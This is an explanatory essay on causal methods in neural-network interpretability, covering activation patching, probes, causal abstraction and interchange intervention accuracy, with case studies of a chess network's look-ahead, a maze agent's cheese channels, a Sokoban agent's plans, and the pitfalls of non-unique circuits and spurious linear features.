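A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Activation patching tests whether a particular activation matters for a decision. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean input and record the activations and the decision.
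2. Run it on a corrupted input, which lacks the information under study, and record the activations again.
3. Repeat the clean run, but replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run and let the later layers continue from there.

Suppose a driving network brakes for a pedestrian, and the corrupted input shows the same street without the pedestrian. If copying a group of activations from the empty street into the run with the pedestrian stops the car from braking, the decision to brake depended on the information in that group. Copying the group from the pedestrian run into the empty-street run tests whether it is enough to make the car brake.

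A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from the activations, so it finds only correlations. If the driving network encodes the colour of the sky but doesn't use it, a probe would still detect it. Patching in activations from a cloudy day would show that the colour doesn't affect braking. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Pearl's hierarchy to check whether the evidence supports the claims.

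### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to find out whether the network itself considers future moves or only recognises promising patterns. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch the activations for one square at a time.

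The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. It corrupted each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, using changes that affected Leela's move much more than the weaker network's. The test therefore targeted whatever Leela had learned and the weaker network had not.

The third move of each solution is the player's second move, made after the opponent's reply. Patching that move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so this would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also patched the other squares, except the first move's destination and the corrupted square. Patching the most influential of these 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would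 lower 50% to 37%.

They also traced how the information travels. A component called an attention head passes information between squares, with one number controlling the flow for each pair. In one head, they zeroed the number for the flow from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, but this alone would not have shown that Leela uses the information.

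The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions. The effects were weaker when the first two moves ended on different squares. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the effects vary with the type of puzzle and are small for the seventh move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Someone who has found the mechanism may therefore still predict the wrong move.

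### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In new mazes, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. One layer about halfway through its network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 activations that works like a map of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that marked the cheese's location.

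They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze, at the point where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the location of the cheese, while the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. Even if they carried only the location of the cheese, replacing the activations would not change the action every time, because the agent often ignores the cheese and two locations may require the same next step.

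The researchers could also edit the activations to give the network a false location for the cheese. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese, so the explanation is incomplete.

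The channels did not show when the agent would ignore the cheese, so Mini and colleagues used statistics on its behaviour to predict this. A simple model based on three distances, such as that from the cheese to the corner, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese and was right for 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. A supervisor who wants to know where an agent will fail may learn more from many test runs than from its activations.

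### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes with interventions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next enter it from, if at all, and another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the agent's activations than from the puzzle itself. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

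To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

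| Route and pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns succeeded about 30% of the time in most cases, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent. The learned patterns still succeeded much more often. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

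The theorems about capable agents left open whether an agent uses the model that an observer can recover from its behaviour. The Sokoban agent's predictions about its own moves and the boxes do influence its actions, which is evidence that it plans even though nobody designed it to. This does not show that the agent has a complete causal model of the game.

### Comparing a network with a simple causal model

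Patching can show that a piece of information matters without showing how the network uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. With this method, researchers express a hypothesis about the whole computation as a small causal model, then test whether the network and the model respond the same way to matching interventions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple causal model computes whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then answers yes if P and Q are equal.

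Suppose the input is two stars, a circle and a square. P is true and Q is false, so the answer is no. The experimenter then takes another input whose second pair matches and copies its value of Q into the model, which changes the answer to yes. If the network works in the same way, copying the corresponding activations should change its answer to yes too. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and calculate

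interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which network and model agree / all swaps

Finding the corresponding activations is difficult. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the first two objects match, so together they represent P. Trained networks usually spread such information across many neurons. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no group of neurons that matched the model. They did find a match after rotating the coordinates, which replaces single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons.

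A method called distributed alignment search learns these combinations by adjusting them until the swaps in the network produce the answers that the causal model predicts. A high score may therefore reflect what the search constructed as well as what the network does.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Many explanations of the same behaviour can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part that could do the task by itself.

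Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. For example, one interpretation of a circuit might be "A or B, but not both" and another "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

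The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that XOR is an unusually permissive test. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so few inputs could rule out an explanation. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

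They discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for the maze agent, because people can change its route without knowing every circuit that tracks the cheese. It is less satisfactory if two explanations imply different behaviour in an untested situation.

Makou and colleagues offer a partial answer from larger networks. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to predict the next word in a repeated sequence, such as D after A B C D … A B C. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but generally worked on both. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by the circuits for most word groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words also worked. In a control experiment,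 the same methods detected different mechanisms in small networks that had them.

Circuits that look different may thus be different samples of one mechanism. The result held when the words changed, but it does not identify the algorithm the mechanism carries out, and the task was simple copying rather than decision-making. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats circuits and their matches with simpler models as non-unique, and compares circuits through simplified representations.

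### A map that can fit any algorithm

Rotations are only one way to translate activations into the variables of a causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. A sufficiently flexible translation can then identify the input from its activations and choose new activations that give the desired answer, so the translation performs the computation that the test is meant to find in the network.

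Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. Language models had to supply the name that completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% with a flexible map, even for untrained models with random weights, but with a linear map it approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

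One reply is therefore to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues note that most research already assumes linear maps, and argue that the choice of which maps to allow is best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. Results from Sutter and colleagues support testing maps on new inputs. The flexible map passed a test on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from training, so the new inputs must differ from the training data in a way that matters.

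### Features that a linear map creates

Restricting the maps does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that even linear maps can produce false matches. Their main example is the carry in two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91, with a carry from the ones to the tens. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer to 81. Using a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment, they found a feature in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that allowed such swaps.

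Two numbers are enough to show how such a feature can be false. Let d be 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there is none, but have no effect on the answer. Let s be 0 for both sums, but lower the answer by ten if someone sets it to −1. A map now defines u = d + s and v = d − s. For 27 + 64, both u and v are 1. For 18 + 11, both are −1. Copying only u from the second sum into the first gives u = −1 and v = 1, which translates back into

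d = (u + v) / 2 = 0 and s = (u − v) / 2 = −1

The answer falls by ten, as the hypothesis predicts. But s was 0 in both original runs, so the network never used it to represent the carry. The map created a connection between two unrelated quantities.

Removing the feature lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random features of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on the feature, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Researchers who run a swap test should therefore also run a removal test.

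These objections apply less to the experiments on agents. The chess and maze studies copied activations without a learned map. The Sokoban probes were learned, and they succeeded in changing the agent's route, but they were trained only to predict future moves. A probe could still find a pattern that changes behaviour by coincidence, which is why the comparison with random patterns matters.

### Whether causal agents are easier to read

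The chess, maze and Sokoban agents were all ordinary networks. Experiments on them show that causal methods help researchers interpret agents, but not that agents built to reason causally are easier to interpret, because none of the experiments compares such agents with ordinary ones. A direct test would train one agent of each kind to the same score, apply the same swaps and removals to both, and compare how accurately researchers could predict the effects on new inputs.

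A causal agent might be easier to test this way because its designer knows where each variable is supposed to be. But a variable may be mislabelled, as in Madapathi's latent model, where setting a variable changed something other than the intended quantity. Even with correct labels, researchers would have to intervene on the policy as well as the world model to find out whether the policy uses the graph.
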